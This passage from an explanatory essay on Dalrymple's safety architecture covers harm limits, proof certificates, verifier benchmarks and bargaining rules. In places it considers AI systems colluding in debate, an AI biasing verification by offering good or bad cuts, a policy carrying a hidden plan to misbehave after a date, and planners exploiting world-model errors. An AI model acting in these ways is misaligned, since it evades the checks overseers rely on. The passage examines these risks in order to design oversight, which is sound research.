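Slow dependence is harder to foresee. A commenter on the compilation imagined AI systems that automate the whole economy, wait until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stop maintaining it. People would die, although nothing had crossed their boundaries. Someone replied that if the AI systems had promised their support, withdrawing it would be a kind of theft, but was unsure how far this argument applied. It would also require a formal theory of promises.

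The 2024 formula does better here because the people who die would have lived if the AI systems had done nothing. Their deaths therefore count, provided that the trajectory continues long enough after the withdrawal to include them. Stakeholders could also forbid the dependence directly, for example by requiring that the hospital can manage without the controller when the deployment ends. Both remedies work only if someone has already thought of dependence, so the elicitors' search would have to include trajectories that go well for years before they end badly.

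### Limits that forbid everything

If the definition of harm is so strict that every breath violates it, no action is permissible. Dalrymple has said that the approach is most likely to fail through paralysis, where the AI system does nothing. A controller that does nothing always passes his harm formula, because the worlds with and without its actions are identical.

The town could easily get into this position. If the engineers included the allowance of 0.1% a day for events nobody has thought of, all three policies would exceed the daily limit, and the battery would earn nothing.

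Dalrymple answers that a useless system is much better than a dangerous one. Stakeholders can also use probabilities instead of absolute bans, ignore trivial violations and allow for consent. But they may loosen the limits because they want the income, rather than because they have learned that the risk is acceptable. To guard against this, they could write down in advance what evidence would justify a change. A coalition competing with less careful developers would find this discipline much harder to keep than a town would, because a paralysed system would leave those developers without competition.

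### Harms of omission

The harm formula counts only harm that a controller causes, not harm it fails to prevent. If the controller detects a fire in the hospital's wiring and raises no alarm, it passes, because the fire would have happened anyway. This is acceptable under the argument in *Safety first*, a short case for Deontic Sufficiency, that safety only requires that actively harmful outcomes do not occur and that people can work out the rest later.

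That is reasonable for a battery, but Dalrymple originally wanted to prevent catastrophes that other people might cause. If someone else releases a virus or builds a dangerous AI system, the victims would have suffered even if the coalition's system had done nothing, so the harm formula does not count their suffering. His claim that the method covers violence and pandemics must therefore rely on the features in the 2022 version. After an initial period, these have to stay near 0 no matter who is responsible, so the AI system has to prevent harm as well as avoid causing it.

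Dalrymple calls such a system a "night watchman". In a 2023 comment reproduced in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, he argues that when new and alien AI systems may arise, something has to be able to credibly threaten force, although perhaps it should only defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. This role gives the AI system far more to do than the harm formula alone would. A watchman that must keep the chance of an engineered pandemic near zero has a reason to inspect every laboratory. If it must also respect the boundaries of everyone who works there, it may find no policy that meets both requirements.

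## Finding a policy and proving that it meets the limits

Once people have a world model and a set of limits, AI systems can look for a policy. In Dalrymple's procedure, a training program proposes policies and a verifier searches for cases where they would violate the limits. The two alternate until the verifier can prove that a policy stays within the limits.

### The loop between training and verification

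For the town's battery, the loop would go roughly like this:

1. Language models suggest strategies to start from, such as keeping more charge in reserve on hot afternoons.
2. A neural network practises trading in the world model. The training program scores it on what the stakeholders want, such as income, and adjusts it after each batch of simulated days. The adjusted network is a candidate policy.
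3. The verifier looks for the worst case that the credal set allows. It may return a counterexample, for instance that the policy exceeds the daily limit if surges come on 3% of days.
4. The training program adds the counterexample to the simulated days, and the network practises again.
5. When the verifier can show that no counterexample exists, it produces a certificate, which the proof checker accepts or rejects.

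Kolly and Segerie suggested using language models at the start because they thought reinforcement learning might need that help to get going. In the 2022 post, davidad compares the search for bad cases to adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a network fail and then train it on them. But his verifier has to account for every case before it can issue a certificate.

Sometimes the verifier will run out of time before it finds a counterexample or a proof. The policy is then not deployed, even if it is safe. Training therefore has to produce policies that are easy to verify as well as good at the task.

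### Which battery policies pass

If surges happen on 3% of days, the top of the engineers' range, the daily risk is 0.15% for policy A, 0.06% for policy B and 0.015% for policy C. The town's limit is 0.1%, so policy A fails. Policies B and C pass, and the stakeholders will have to bargain over which to use.

Policy A would meet the limit if surges came on 2% of days or fewer. An engineer who replaced the range with a single guess of 1.5% would have calculated a risk of 0.075% and approved the policy. That guess would have been reasonable, since it lies inside the range and is close to the 1.65% that an engineer gets by treating each possible average wait between surges as equally likely. But if surges come on 3% of days, policy A would leave the hospital without power about once every 22 months, rather than less than once every three and a half years as the engineer expected.

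### How branch and bound covers every case

Simple arithmetic was enough for the battery, but a neural network's output depends on its inputs in a far more complicated way. A price or a temperature can also take infinitely many values, so nobody can test them all. Branch and bound avoids this problem by checking whole ranges of values at once.

Suppose the strain on the battery's cable is x(1 − x), where x is the charge as a fraction of full capacity, and the engineers want to prove that the strain never exceeds 0.3. Calculus shows that the maximum is 0.25. The verifier uses a cruder method that also works on formulas too complicated for calculus. For any range of x, it multiplies the largest possible x by the largest possible 1 − x, and the true strain in that range can't be higher than the product.

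- For the full range, from 0 to 1, the bound is 1 × 1 = 1, which is too high to prove anything.
- The verifier cuts the range into quarters and gets bounds of 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The two outer quarters need no more work.
- It halves the two middle quarters. From 0.25 to 0.375 the bound is about 0.28, which is low enough, but from 0.375 to 0.5 it is about 0.31. The other side is a mirror image.
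- It halves the two remaining ranges, and now all the bounds are below 0.3.

The verifier has calculated 13 bounds and ended with eight ranges that together cover everything from 0 to 1, and this list of ranges is the proof. If the engineers had claimed that the strain never exceeds 0.2, the verifier would have kept cutting near the middle until it tried x = 0.5 and found a strain of 0.25, which is a counterexample.

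An AI system that had seen many similar problems might have suggested better cuts, such as 0.3, 0.42, 0.51, 0.61 and 0.76. These give six ranges, which all pass at the first attempt. On a formula with hundreds of variables, a check that would otherwise never finish could take an hour with good cuts.

The engineers don't have to trust this AI system. If it wrongly labels a range as passing, the label has no effect, because the verifier calculates every bound itself. If it leaves out a range, the verifier detects that the list doesn't cover everything from 0 to 1. Useless cuts, such as thousands of tiny slivers near 0, only make the verifier take longer or run out of time. This is what Dalrymple means by heuristics that affect how much computation a check takes but not whether its result is correct.

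Dalrymple agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, that two AI systems debating each other in front of a human judge will probably collude as they approach superintelligence. He would instead have AI systems suggest where to cut a range, because that seems to him a "pretty ineffectual" way for them to coordinate or seek power.

The AI system could still influence which policies pass. If it suggests good cuts for some policies and bad cuts for others, the verifier will finish checking only the policies with good cuts, and the stakeholders will have to choose from those. Every policy they see would still meet the limits, so how much this matters depends on what the limits leave out.

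Kolly and Segerie describe an early project to build such a heuristic. Researchers would record what the hand-written heuristics in an existing solver do on many problems, train a language model to imitate them, and replace them with the model. They would then use reinforcement learning to train the model to help the solver finish sooner. If the model made things up, its bad suggestions would only waste time.

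### One certificate in full

The town's second limit is harder to check than the daily one. It allows at most a 1% chance of an outage over a whole deployment, so the proof has to follow the policy from day to day. A barrier certificate can do this. It gives every state of the world model a number, V, that works like a running estimate of the danger. For the town, V must meet four conditions:

1. V is never negative.
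2. V is at least 1 in every state where an outage has happened.
3. V is at most 0.01 in the starting state, because the limit is 1%.
4. From every state, the average value of V on the next day is no higher than its value today. This must hold for every surge probability from 1% to 3%.

Mathematicians call a quantity that meets the fourth condition a supermartingale. Its average never rises, so the average of V at the end of the deployment, over all the ways the deployment could go, is at most V's starting value. V is at least 1 if there has been an outage and at least 0 otherwise, so the chance of an outage is at most that final average, and therefore at most V's starting value.

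Suppose the town wants to use policy B for a week. Someone proposes this certificate:

V = 1 if there has been an outage, and otherwise V = 0.0006 × (days left)

V starts at 7 × 0.0006 = 0.0042, so if the certificate is valid, the chance of an outage during the week is at most 0.42%. The first three conditions clearly hold. The fourth holds because V never rises on average. If there has been no outage yet, the chance that V jumps to 1 that day is at most 0.06%, which adds at most 0.0006 to the average, and having one day fewer left takes 0.0006 away. After an outage, V stays at 1.

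Now suppose an AI system proposes 0.0004, which corresponds to surges on 2% of days, instead of 0.0006. V would start at 0.0028. But if surges come on 3% of days, the average value of V after the first day is about 0.0030, so the fourth condition fails. The proof checker would reject this certificate, although it would be valid if the engineers knew that surges came on 2% of days.

The check is easy here because it takes only 14 small calculations, one for each end of the range on each of the seven days. A realistic model would also include charge, prices and temperature, and V might be a neural network. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how to find such a certificate. Researchers train a network on sample runs of the model, then use an SMT solver, which decides whether any values can make a formula true, to search for any state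 where a condition fails. They can also train the policy and its certificate together.

A barrier certificate shows that something bad is unlikely, but a controller that does nothing may satisfy it too. To show that a policy also gets the system to its goal, researchers can require V to fall on average by at least a fixed amount at every step until the system gets there. V can't go below 0, so it can't keep falling forever. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale, a certificate that covers both requirements, and a method for learning it at the same time as the policy.

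ARIA wanted many projects to share the tools for this work. ARIA's *Backed by £59m, this programme aims to develop the safety standards* describes a common language and platform for maintaining models and specifications, and for checking proof certificates.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis is true only if all this works for very capable policies in a very large world model. In 2023, Kolly and Segerie were encouraged by how fast neural network verifiers had improved, reporting that the best methods could handle about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million by 2022. Those figures are now dated, and the number of neurons is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a question about a small network can be harder to answer than a question about a large one.

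An annual competition gives a better idea of what current verifiers can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 verifiers on the same questions. Each question consists of a network, a range of inputs, a claim about the outputs and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or about 94%. It proved the claim in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it uses branch and bound on graphics processors.

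The table shows some of the questions that the organisers set. The tools did not necessarily answer all of them.

| Task | Parameters in the network | Numbers in the input | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | about 30 seconds |
| Safety certificates for small control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | about 90 seconds |
| Warnings of aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | about 2 minutes |
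| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Predicting power flows in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 10 minutes |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 minutes |

The high score needs careful interpretation because researchers simplified the networks for several tasks so that verifiers could handle them. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of their test images correctly. Most of the networks are also tiny compared with a large language model, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters. However, researchers removed many easy questions from some of the sets, which made those sets harder.

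Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be worse at their task. One set of questions used image classifiers that Kaulen had trained with verification in mind. The first classified 84% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66% that the answer was right and would stay right under any tiny change to the pixels. A wider version classified 85% correctly, but the proven share fell to 60%. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each question, and it ran out of time on 14% of them, up from 7% for the first network. If something similar holds for policies, a coalition that insists on proofs will have to accept weaker policies than its competitors use.

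The verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one wrong or unsupported answer from eight of the 13 tools. The winner had one, and an early version of Agate had 955. The organisers can easily detect a wrong counterexample by running the network on it, but a wrong claim that no counterexample exists may go unnoticed unless another tool finds one. They therefore include some questions with known answers, and they hope to eventually require a proof with every such claim. Until then, users have to trust thousands of lines of verifier code, whereas OAA would have them trust only a small proof checker.

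Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can decide borderline cases. So even if a proof is correct under that assumption, a policy that only just meets its limit could exceed it on real hardware.

### From one decision to a running system

Most of the competition's questions are about a single decision, such as whether a network labels an image correctly. A policy acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation in which it acts next, so a proof about a policy has to cover the whole sequence of actions.

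*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) did this for digital circuits. Suppose a circuit must eventually grant every request it receives. A small automaton monitors the circuit and returns to certain marked states forever if some request is never granted. A neural network is trained to assign a number to every combination of circuit state and automaton state. The number must never rise, and it must fall every time the automaton leaves a marked state. Since the number can't keep falling forever, the automaton can't keep returning to marked states, so the circuit eventually grants every request.

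The researchers trained the network on random runs of the circuit and then had a solver check every possible step. If the solver found a step where the number did not behave as required, they could use it for more training. They tested the method on 194 standard hardware problems, with time limits of up to five hours. On average, the method completed 60% more tasks than ABC, a leading academic tool, and 11% more than the best commercial one. This is good evidence that learned certificates can beat older methods, although people designed these circuits and know exactly how they work.

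Physical systems are harder because their quantities vary continuously and their surroundings are uncertain. To prove that such a system settles down, engineers often use a Lyapunov function, which decreases over time like the energy of a pendulum that friction brings to rest. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tests its method on a ring of up to eight connected parts, each with one variable. With a standard linear controller, the region that the system never leaves shrank from 60% of the possible states for two parts to 0.55% for eight. A national grid has many thousands of variables, and the paper calls formal verification in many dimensions an open challenge for the whole field.

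The most promising response is to prove properties of small parts and combine the results. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) applies this to lines of vehicles, groups of drones and small electricity grids. Parts with the same structure can share a proof. Verification for a line of automated and human-driven vehicles took 61 seconds instead of 236 when the method reused existing controllers and retrained only locally.

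*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) instead divides a task into stages, each with its own policy and reach-avoid supermartingale. The chances of failure add up over the stages, so if a task has 100 stages and may fail at most 1% of the time, each stage can fail only about 0.01% of the time. The method is therefore designed to reduce the risk of each stage and to skip proofs for stages that the overall result doesn't depend on.

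*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that methods that learn from samples would need a prohibitive number of them if applied directly to a large network, and that the compositional alternatives, which combine proofs about the network's parts, rely mainly on small-gain arguments. These arguments require each part to pass on less disturbance than it receives, so that disturbances die out as they travel. Ordinary fluctuations in a power grid may meet this condition, but the cascading blackouts that operators most want to rule out do not, because each line that fails overloads its neighbours.

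The hypothesis is therefore plausible for small controllers and for circuits, but unproven for anything like the policy Dalrymple had in mind in 2022. Kolly and Segerie expected the top-level policy to function almost like an AGI, even though narrower policies would handle the details. They were unsure whether model checking for trained agents, which then worked only in simple environments, could scale up within a few years. The reviewer who doubted that anyone could verify a robot factory was sceptical of this too, and added that proving things about GPT-4 might be nearly as hard as proving things about a far more intelligent system. Research since then has not shown how to prove things about either.

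### What better machine-written proofs would change

AI systems have become much better at mathematics and at writing code, which should speed up some of the work. For example, two developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, in two months. Ladner and colleagues report that it answered 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, and list no wrong answers from it.

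OAA also requires someone to formally verify the verifier itself. Kolly and Segerie suggest building on the process that produced CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and seL4, an operating system kernel verified in a similar way. Such proofs used to take experts years. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce that work. They could also prove general results, for example that a new way of calculating bounds is valid.

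They may not help as much with proofs about a particular trained network. The theorems that mathematicians care about usually have proofs that fit in a paper, but the shortest proof that a network stays within a limit may be a long list of cases. For 30 neurons that can each be on or off, the verifier may have to check about a billion combinations. A better prover can find a shortcut if there is one, but many networks may not have one. Training could favour networks that do, though this would somewhat reduce their performance.

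Better provers also don't make the premises true. An AI system could write a flawless proof that policy A meets the daily limit if surges come on 1.5% of days, but the policy could still exceed the limit if surges are more common.

### Soares and the pressure on the theorem

Nate Soares restated the plan in a comment under davidad's 2022 post. He used a test problem popular with alignment researchers, in which an AI system must put two strawberries on a plate without having any other large effect on the world. The strawberries must be identical down to their cells, but not their molecules. People would first build a world model covering everything from quantum chemistry to plates, and represent their uncertainty with a credal set. They could then write a logical statement that a certain policy makes the strawberries and does nothing else important, with fairly high probability in every model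 in the set.

A capable but untrusted AI system would search for a policy and a proof that the policy meets the limits in every model in the set. Any dangerous policy should fail in at least one of those models, so nobody could prove that it meets the limits in all of them.

Soares said he was only trying to restate the idea, and mentioned two difficulties he considered obvious. One is that finding such a policy is essentially the same task as building and aligning an AGI. The other is that anything able to find it is "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". He still thought a logical statement of this kind would be valuable, even if it could not withstand a superintelligent adversary. Kolly and Segerie quote him as sceptical of Dalrymple's technical hopes but impressed that Dalrymple had a plan that might be feasible if those hopes came true.

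The second difficulty can arise even if nobody is malicious. Suppose one in 10,000 of the policies that pass the verifier does so only because of an error in the world model. If the stakeholders picked a passing policy at random, they would almost certainly get a good one. But if a planner picks the highest-scoring policy from a million that pass, about 100 of the million will be bad, and those may well have the highest scores because the error makes something dangerous look harmless. The more policies the planner searches, the more likely it is to find a bad one.

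Dalrymple does not seem to have answered this objection directly, but several of his comments are relevant. He agrees that nobody will ever fully understand a useful neural network, so he doesn't want to depend on people inspecting it. A model checker examines the entire network, including parts nobody can interpret. If the network contained a plan to misbehave after a certain date, and the world model included that date and the resulting harm, the proof would fail.

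This deals with anything hidden in the policy, but Soares's objection also applies to errors in the model. Dalrymple's most relevant answer, given in a footnote, is to make the world model the planner's only source of information. Such a planner can't tell where the model differs from reality, so it can't deliberately exploit the differences. It could still find them by accident, as in the example of the million policies, but this is a weaker threat than an adversary who knows where the errors are.

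The language models that suggest the first strategies weaken this protection because they were trained on much of what people have written, including facts that the modellers left out. A language model might have learned that rapid charging overheats batteries, for example, and if the world model omits this, the language model could suggest a strategy that depends on the omission. Dalrymple could do without these language models, but then the planner would have to find good strategies in an enormous world model by trial and error alone.

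Another precaution would be to test the chosen policy in a second world model, built by a separate team and never used to train the planner. If the two teams made different mistakes, most policies that exploited an error in the first model would fail in the second. But both teams would read the same scientific papers and probably use similar AI modellers, so they would share some mistakes, and the test would miss policies that exploited those.

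## Settling conflicts between stakeholders by bargaining

Policies B and C both meet the town's limits, so the choice between them depends on what else people want. The hospital takes no part in this choice, because its protection is a hard limit that nobody can bargain away. The conflict is between the town's households and the company that operates the battery for a share of the profit. The households prefer policy C because it trades less, which keeps more charge in reserve and means the cooling fan runs less. The operator prefers policy B because it earns more.

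### What the solver calculates

The bargaining solver starts with what each policy is worth to each stakeholder. For the town, the utilities are:

| | Households | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Policy B | 2 | 8 |
| Policy C | 6 | 3 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

These numbers represent each party's preferences over gambles. The operator scores policy B at 8 and policy C at 3, which means it is indifferent between getting policy C for certain and taking a gamble with a 37.5% chance of policy B and a 62.5% chance of no agreement. The two columns have different units, so a 6 for the households can't be compared with a 6 for the operator.

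The solver could choose the policy with the highest weighted sum of the parties' utilities. This is policy B if the households have less than five ninths of the weight, and policy C if they have more. No weighting selects a compromise, because the planner found no policy between the two.

A lottery between the policies can provide a compromise. If policy B is chosen with probability p, the households' expected utility is 6 − 4p and the operator's is 3 + 5p. Every such lottery is Pareto-optimal, since raising p always helps the operator and hurts the households. davidad requires a Pareto-optimal outcome but does not name a rule for choosing among the possible ones.

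He does suggest taking the random numbers from drand, a public service in which several organisations jointly produce numbers that none of them can predict or control. The town could announce in advance which future number it will use, and that it will choose policy B if that number, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is below 0.45. Anyone could then check the result. The town could also avoid the draw by running policy B on 45% of days, but this would not work for a one-time decision.

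### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He described a bargain by the pairs of utilities that two parties can reach together and by the disagreement point, the pair they get if they fail to agree. The reachable pairs form a closed, bounded and convex set. Allowing lotteries makes the set convex. Nash then required that:

- No other reachable outcome is better for one party without being worse for the other.
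- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same.
- Changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility does not change the outcome.
- If some outcomes that the rule did not choose become unavailable, the choice stays the same. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. It maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. For the town, where both disagreement utilities are 0, the product is:

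(6 − 4p) × (3 + 5p) = 18 + 18p − 20p²

The product is largest when p = 0.45. The households then expect 4.2 and the operator 5.25, so their product is 22.05, compared with 16 for policy B alone and 18 for policy C alone.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the independence condition. To illustrate their objection with the town, suppose the planner finds a policy D that is worth 6 to the households, like policy C, but 5 to the operator instead of 3. Nash's rule now chooses policy D for certain. The operator gets 5, less than the 5.25 it expected before, although the only change was the addition of an option it prefers to policy C.

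Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with monotonicity. Suppose new options let one party get at least as much as before at every level the other might demand, without changing the other's best possible result. Monotonicity requires that the first party not end up with less. Again, only one rule satisfies this and Nash's other conditions. It gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain and makes that fraction as high as possible.

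The households can get at most 6 and the operator at most 8. Each gets the same fraction of its maximum when (6 − 4p)/6 = (3 + 5p)/8, which gives p ≈ 0.48. The expected utilities are then about 4.06 for the households and 5.42 for the operator, or 68% of each maximum. If policy D is added, the rule selects policy B with probability 0.36 and policy D otherwise, and the operator's expected utility rises to 6.08.

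This rule also has a weakness, because its answer can depend on options it would not choose. Suppose the town forbids any lottery that gives policy B more than a 60% chance. Neither rule would have chosen such a lottery, so Nash's answer stays at 0.45. But the most the operator can hope for falls from 8 to 6, which lowers the Kalai–Smorodinsky answer to one third. Stakeholders would therefore have a reason to fight over options that nobody expects to win, and the agenda-setting system that decides what is open to negotiation would have more influence over the result.

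With three or more parties, the equal-fractions rule can also select an outcome that could be made better for one party without making anyone else worse off. Dalrymple asks for a Pareto-optimal outcome, so a solver based on this rule would need a further step.

### What each party gets without agreement

The calculation so far assumes that the battery stands idle if talks fail. The old contract might continue instead, under which the operator uses a crude trading rule worth 3 to itself and nothing to the households. The table shows how this changes the result and includes a threat by the operator, explained below. Each pair gives the households' utility first.

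| If talks fail | Disagreement point | Nash: chance of B | Nash: utilities | Kalai–Smorodinsky: chance of B | Kalai–Smorodinsky: utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The battery stands idle | (0, 0) | 0.45 | (4.2, 5.25) | 0.48 | (4.06, 5.42) |
| The old contract continues | (0, 3) | 0.75 | (3, 6.75) | 0.6 | (3.6, 6) |
| The operator carries out a threat | (−2, −1) | 0.6 | (3.6, 6) | 0.53 | (3.89, 5.63) |

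If the old contract continues, the households lose more than a quarter of their expected utility under Nash's rule, even though the policies and everyone's opinion of them stay the same. So the choice of disagreement point can matter more than the choice between the two rules.

The disagreement point is chosen separately from the baseline in the harm limit. It describes what the parties can fall back on, so the town might reasonably use the old contract as the disagreement point and still measure harm against an idle battery.

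For OAA's original purpose, there are at least three candidates for the fallback. The first is the status quo, meaning wherever the world is heading without the policy. The second is a world in which nobody deploys very powerful AI. This would favour people who have little to gain from a race, but it isn't a believable fallback for a laboratory that can deploy a system alone. The third is an AI race, which is probably the most realistic and has awkward consequences.

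Suppose a laboratory gives itself a 60% chance of winning the race, and values a safe victory at 10 and everything else at 0. The race is worth 3 to it if it thinks half of all victories would end in catastrophe, and 6 if it dismisses the danger. In the town example, a fallback of 3 gives the operator a 75% chance of policy B under Nash's rule, and a fallback of 6 gives it policy B for certain. So a party gets more from the bargain if it worries less about catastrophe. Dalrymple's argument for joining a coalition, as quoted by Kolly and Segerie, depends on decision-makers believing that a race carries a substantial risk of existential catastrophe even for the winner.

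Parties can also make the fallback worse on purpose. In Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), each party first commits to a threat, and the fallback is what happens if both threats are carried out. Suppose the operator threatens to withdraw its maintenance staff if talks fail, which would lower the operator's utility by 1 and the households' by 2. Under Nash's rule, this threat raises the operator's chance of getting policy B from 45% to 60%, even though the operator never has to carry it out. A party that could build a dangerous AI system might use that ability as a threat in the same way.

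The coalition could refuse to count losses that one party would deliberately inflict on another. This would protect the households if they can hire other staff, or if nobody believes the threat, but it would not keep a party in the agreement if that party could do better by leaving.

### Exaggerated preferences

Each party also has an incentive to misreport what it wants. If the operator claims that policy C is worth only 1 to it, Nash's rule raises the chance of policy B to about 68%. The operator's true expected utility rises from 5.25 to 6.39, and the households' falls to 3.29. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is less sensitive here, giving policy B a chance of about 57%, but the operator still gains by lying.

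If the households respond by claiming that policy B is worth nothing to them, Nash's rule moves the chance back to about 43%. That is close to the result honest reports would give, but partly by luck. With many policies, false reports from both sides could lead the solver to a policy that is worse for both than another on the list. The town could check the operator's claims against the operator's accounts, but it has no similar way to check how much the households dislike the noise of a fan.

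Exaggeration is easier to discourage when people are choosing a single number, such as the daily limit on outages. If everyone proposes a figure and the town takes the median, someone who wants 0.1% gains nothing by proposing 0.001%, as long as people prefer figures closer to the one they want. No such simple remedy exists for choosing among many policies.

### Comparing and weighting the parties

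Neither rule compares one party's utility with another's. If the households multiplied all their numbers by ten, both answers would stay the same. This stops people from gaining influence just by reporting larger numbers, but it also means the rules can't take need into account. The households' gain from policy C might be a quieter street or heating in winter, and the solver would treat both the same as long as the ratios were the same. A rule that equalised the gains themselves would choose policy B with probability one third, giving each party 4.67, but it would require a common unit for comparing the gains.

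People can instead give the parties different weights. The weighted version of Nash's rule raises each party's gain to the power of that party's weight, then multiplies the results. If the households have twice the operator's weight, the chance of policy B falls from 45% to 10%, and the utilities become 5.6 and 3.5.

The same thing happens if the households split into two groups with identical wishes and each group takes its own seat. Parties bargaining under Nash's rule would therefore compete for seats. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a duplicate seat does not change the outcome. This removes the incentive to split, but it also means that a village and a country of a billion people would count equally if each had one seat.

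Kolly and Segerie ask who the stakeholders would be for the whole plan: countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies, generations or people not yet born. They also ask how each would be represented and weighted. In the annex to their explanation, Dalrymple concedes that imposing the architecture is not enough and that someone must also specify who gets high bargaining power. He mentions citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. A bargaining rule cannot settle this question because it requires a list of the parties before bargaining can start.

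### Stakeholders who believe different things

Dalrymple would let stakeholders contribute their own goals and "even differing world-models". If the solver uses each party's own model to calculate that party's utility, it may find agreements that are possible only because at least one party's model is wrong.

Suppose the households believe that surges happen on 3% of days and the operator believes 1%. A new policy would pay the households 10 if there are at least eight surges in a year and otherwise pay the operator 10. The households think they have about an 85% chance of being paid, so they value the policy at 8.5. The operator thinks it has a 97% chance and values it at 9.7. Both prefer this bet to policies B and C, so the solver would choose it, even though their expected payments add up to about 18 and only 10 would be paid.

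The credal set can prevent this. If both parties instead judge the bet by its worst case over every surge probability from 1% to 3%, it is worth about 0.3 to the households and 1.5 to the operator, and neither wants it.

The cautious approach to the safety limits would be to require a proof that a policy meets them in every stakeholder's model, but this would let stakeholders manipulate the result by misreporting what they believe, not just what they want. Policy B breaks the daily limit of 0.1% if surges come on more than 5% of days. The households could claim that surges might come on 10% of days, which would eliminate policy B and guarantee them policy C. Reviewers of the world model would have to catch this, because the solver would receive only the remaining policies.

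Judging policies by their worst case also changes what a lottery is worth. Suppose nobody knows whether power prices will be steady or volatile next year. To the households, policy B is worth 2 if prices are steady and 8 if they are volatile, while policy C is worth 10 if they are steady and 6 if they are volatile. In the worst case the policies are worth 2 and 6, as in the original table. But a lottery with a 40% chance of policy B and a 60% chance of policy C has an expected utility of 6.8 in either case, which is better than the worst case of choosing policy C outright. Nash's rule would choose this lottery, giving the households 6.8 and the operator 5.

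However, the households can count on the 6.8 only before the draw. Afterwards they have one policy or the other, worth 2 or 6 in its worst case, and the average of those, weighted by the odds of the draw, is 4.4. The solver's instructions must therefore specify whether to take the worst case before or after the draw. The same problem of order arises when a model contains a coin and a switch.

### The vote after the solver

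The solver only proposes a policy, which the stakeholders review and vote on whether to deploy. According to Kolly and Segerie, people would also examine the policy with other safety methods, such as red teaming (deliberately trying to make it fail) and interpretability (studying what happens inside a neural network). They say interpretability may not be essential if the proof works, but Dalrymple expects at least one stakeholder to want some interpretability work.

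Both bargaining rules give everyone at least as much as they would get at the disagreement point. If the solver's numbers were right and rejection led back to that point, nobody would have a reason to vote no. A vote against the policy may therefore mean that the elicitors misunderstood someone, that the solver used the wrong disagreement point, or that people no longer trust the model.

Stakeholders may also reject a proposal as a tactic. If the households hold 60% of the votes, they could reject every lottery until the operator accepts policy C. A majority vote can thus undo the balance the solver was meant to strike. Requiring unanimity would prevent this but let any single party hold out for more. Dalrymple allows for other voting rules, so stakeholders could agree on a rule such as a two-thirds majority before they know which policies are available.

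The vote would also have to come before the draw. The households might accept a lottery worth 4.2 to them, but if the draw picked policy B, they would be left with 2 and would want to vote again.

### ARIA's projects on preference aggregation

The roadmap in Kolly and Segerie's annex, much of which Dalrymple wrote, called for a worked-out bargaining mechanism by late 2024 or 2025. In October 2024, Dalrymple's programme offered £3.4 million for up to 18 months of work by two to six teams in economics, law and the social sciences. It sought bargaining solutions that could handle irreconcilable differences in goals and attitudes to risk, including ways to find the chosen policy without training too many others. It also sought work on how groups could deliberate about specifications and how to govern the organisations that build such systems.

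Another request was for "societal risk curves". Engineers in nuclear power and aviation use these to show how often people will tolerate accidents of each size. For example, a town might accept an accident in its power system that kills one person every thousand years, but one that kills a hundred only once in a million years. With such a curve, the harm limit could depend on the number of victims.

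Dalrymple's programme selected six teams:

- Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, leads a project on AI systems that follow the law.
- Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, of the Meaning Alignment Institute, work on better formal models of society.
- Alex Petropoulos, of the Centre for Future Generations, studies how organisations that develop advanced AI could use it in their own governance.
- Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe and Yang Zhang work on verifying an AI system's safety while protecting private information.
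- Aviv Ovadya, of the AI & Democracy Foundation, works on writing AI specifications through public deliberation.
- Markus Brill, of the University of Warwick, leads the project closest to the bargaining solver, on aggregating people's preferences about safety.

Brill's project supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper on which options a society should consent to. Each voter says how much she likes each option and which ones she finds acceptable. The output is a set of permitted options, possibly empty, from which a later procedure chooses. The paper gives three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

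Their preferred rule, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, combines majority support with protection for minorities. A group can block an option if everyone in it finds the option unacceptable and ranks it low enough. How low depends on the group's size compared with the number of people who accept the option. Suppose 20 of 100 voters object to one of ten options, and the other 80 accept it. The group's blocking power is 20/80, or 25%, so its members can block the option only if they all prefer at least eight others. If only 50 people accepted the option, the blocking power would be 20/50, or 40%, and preferring seven others would be enough.

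Dong and colleagues tested several rules on five datasets, including political surveys, people's priorities for kidney transplants, and rankings of AI-written answers to ethical questions:

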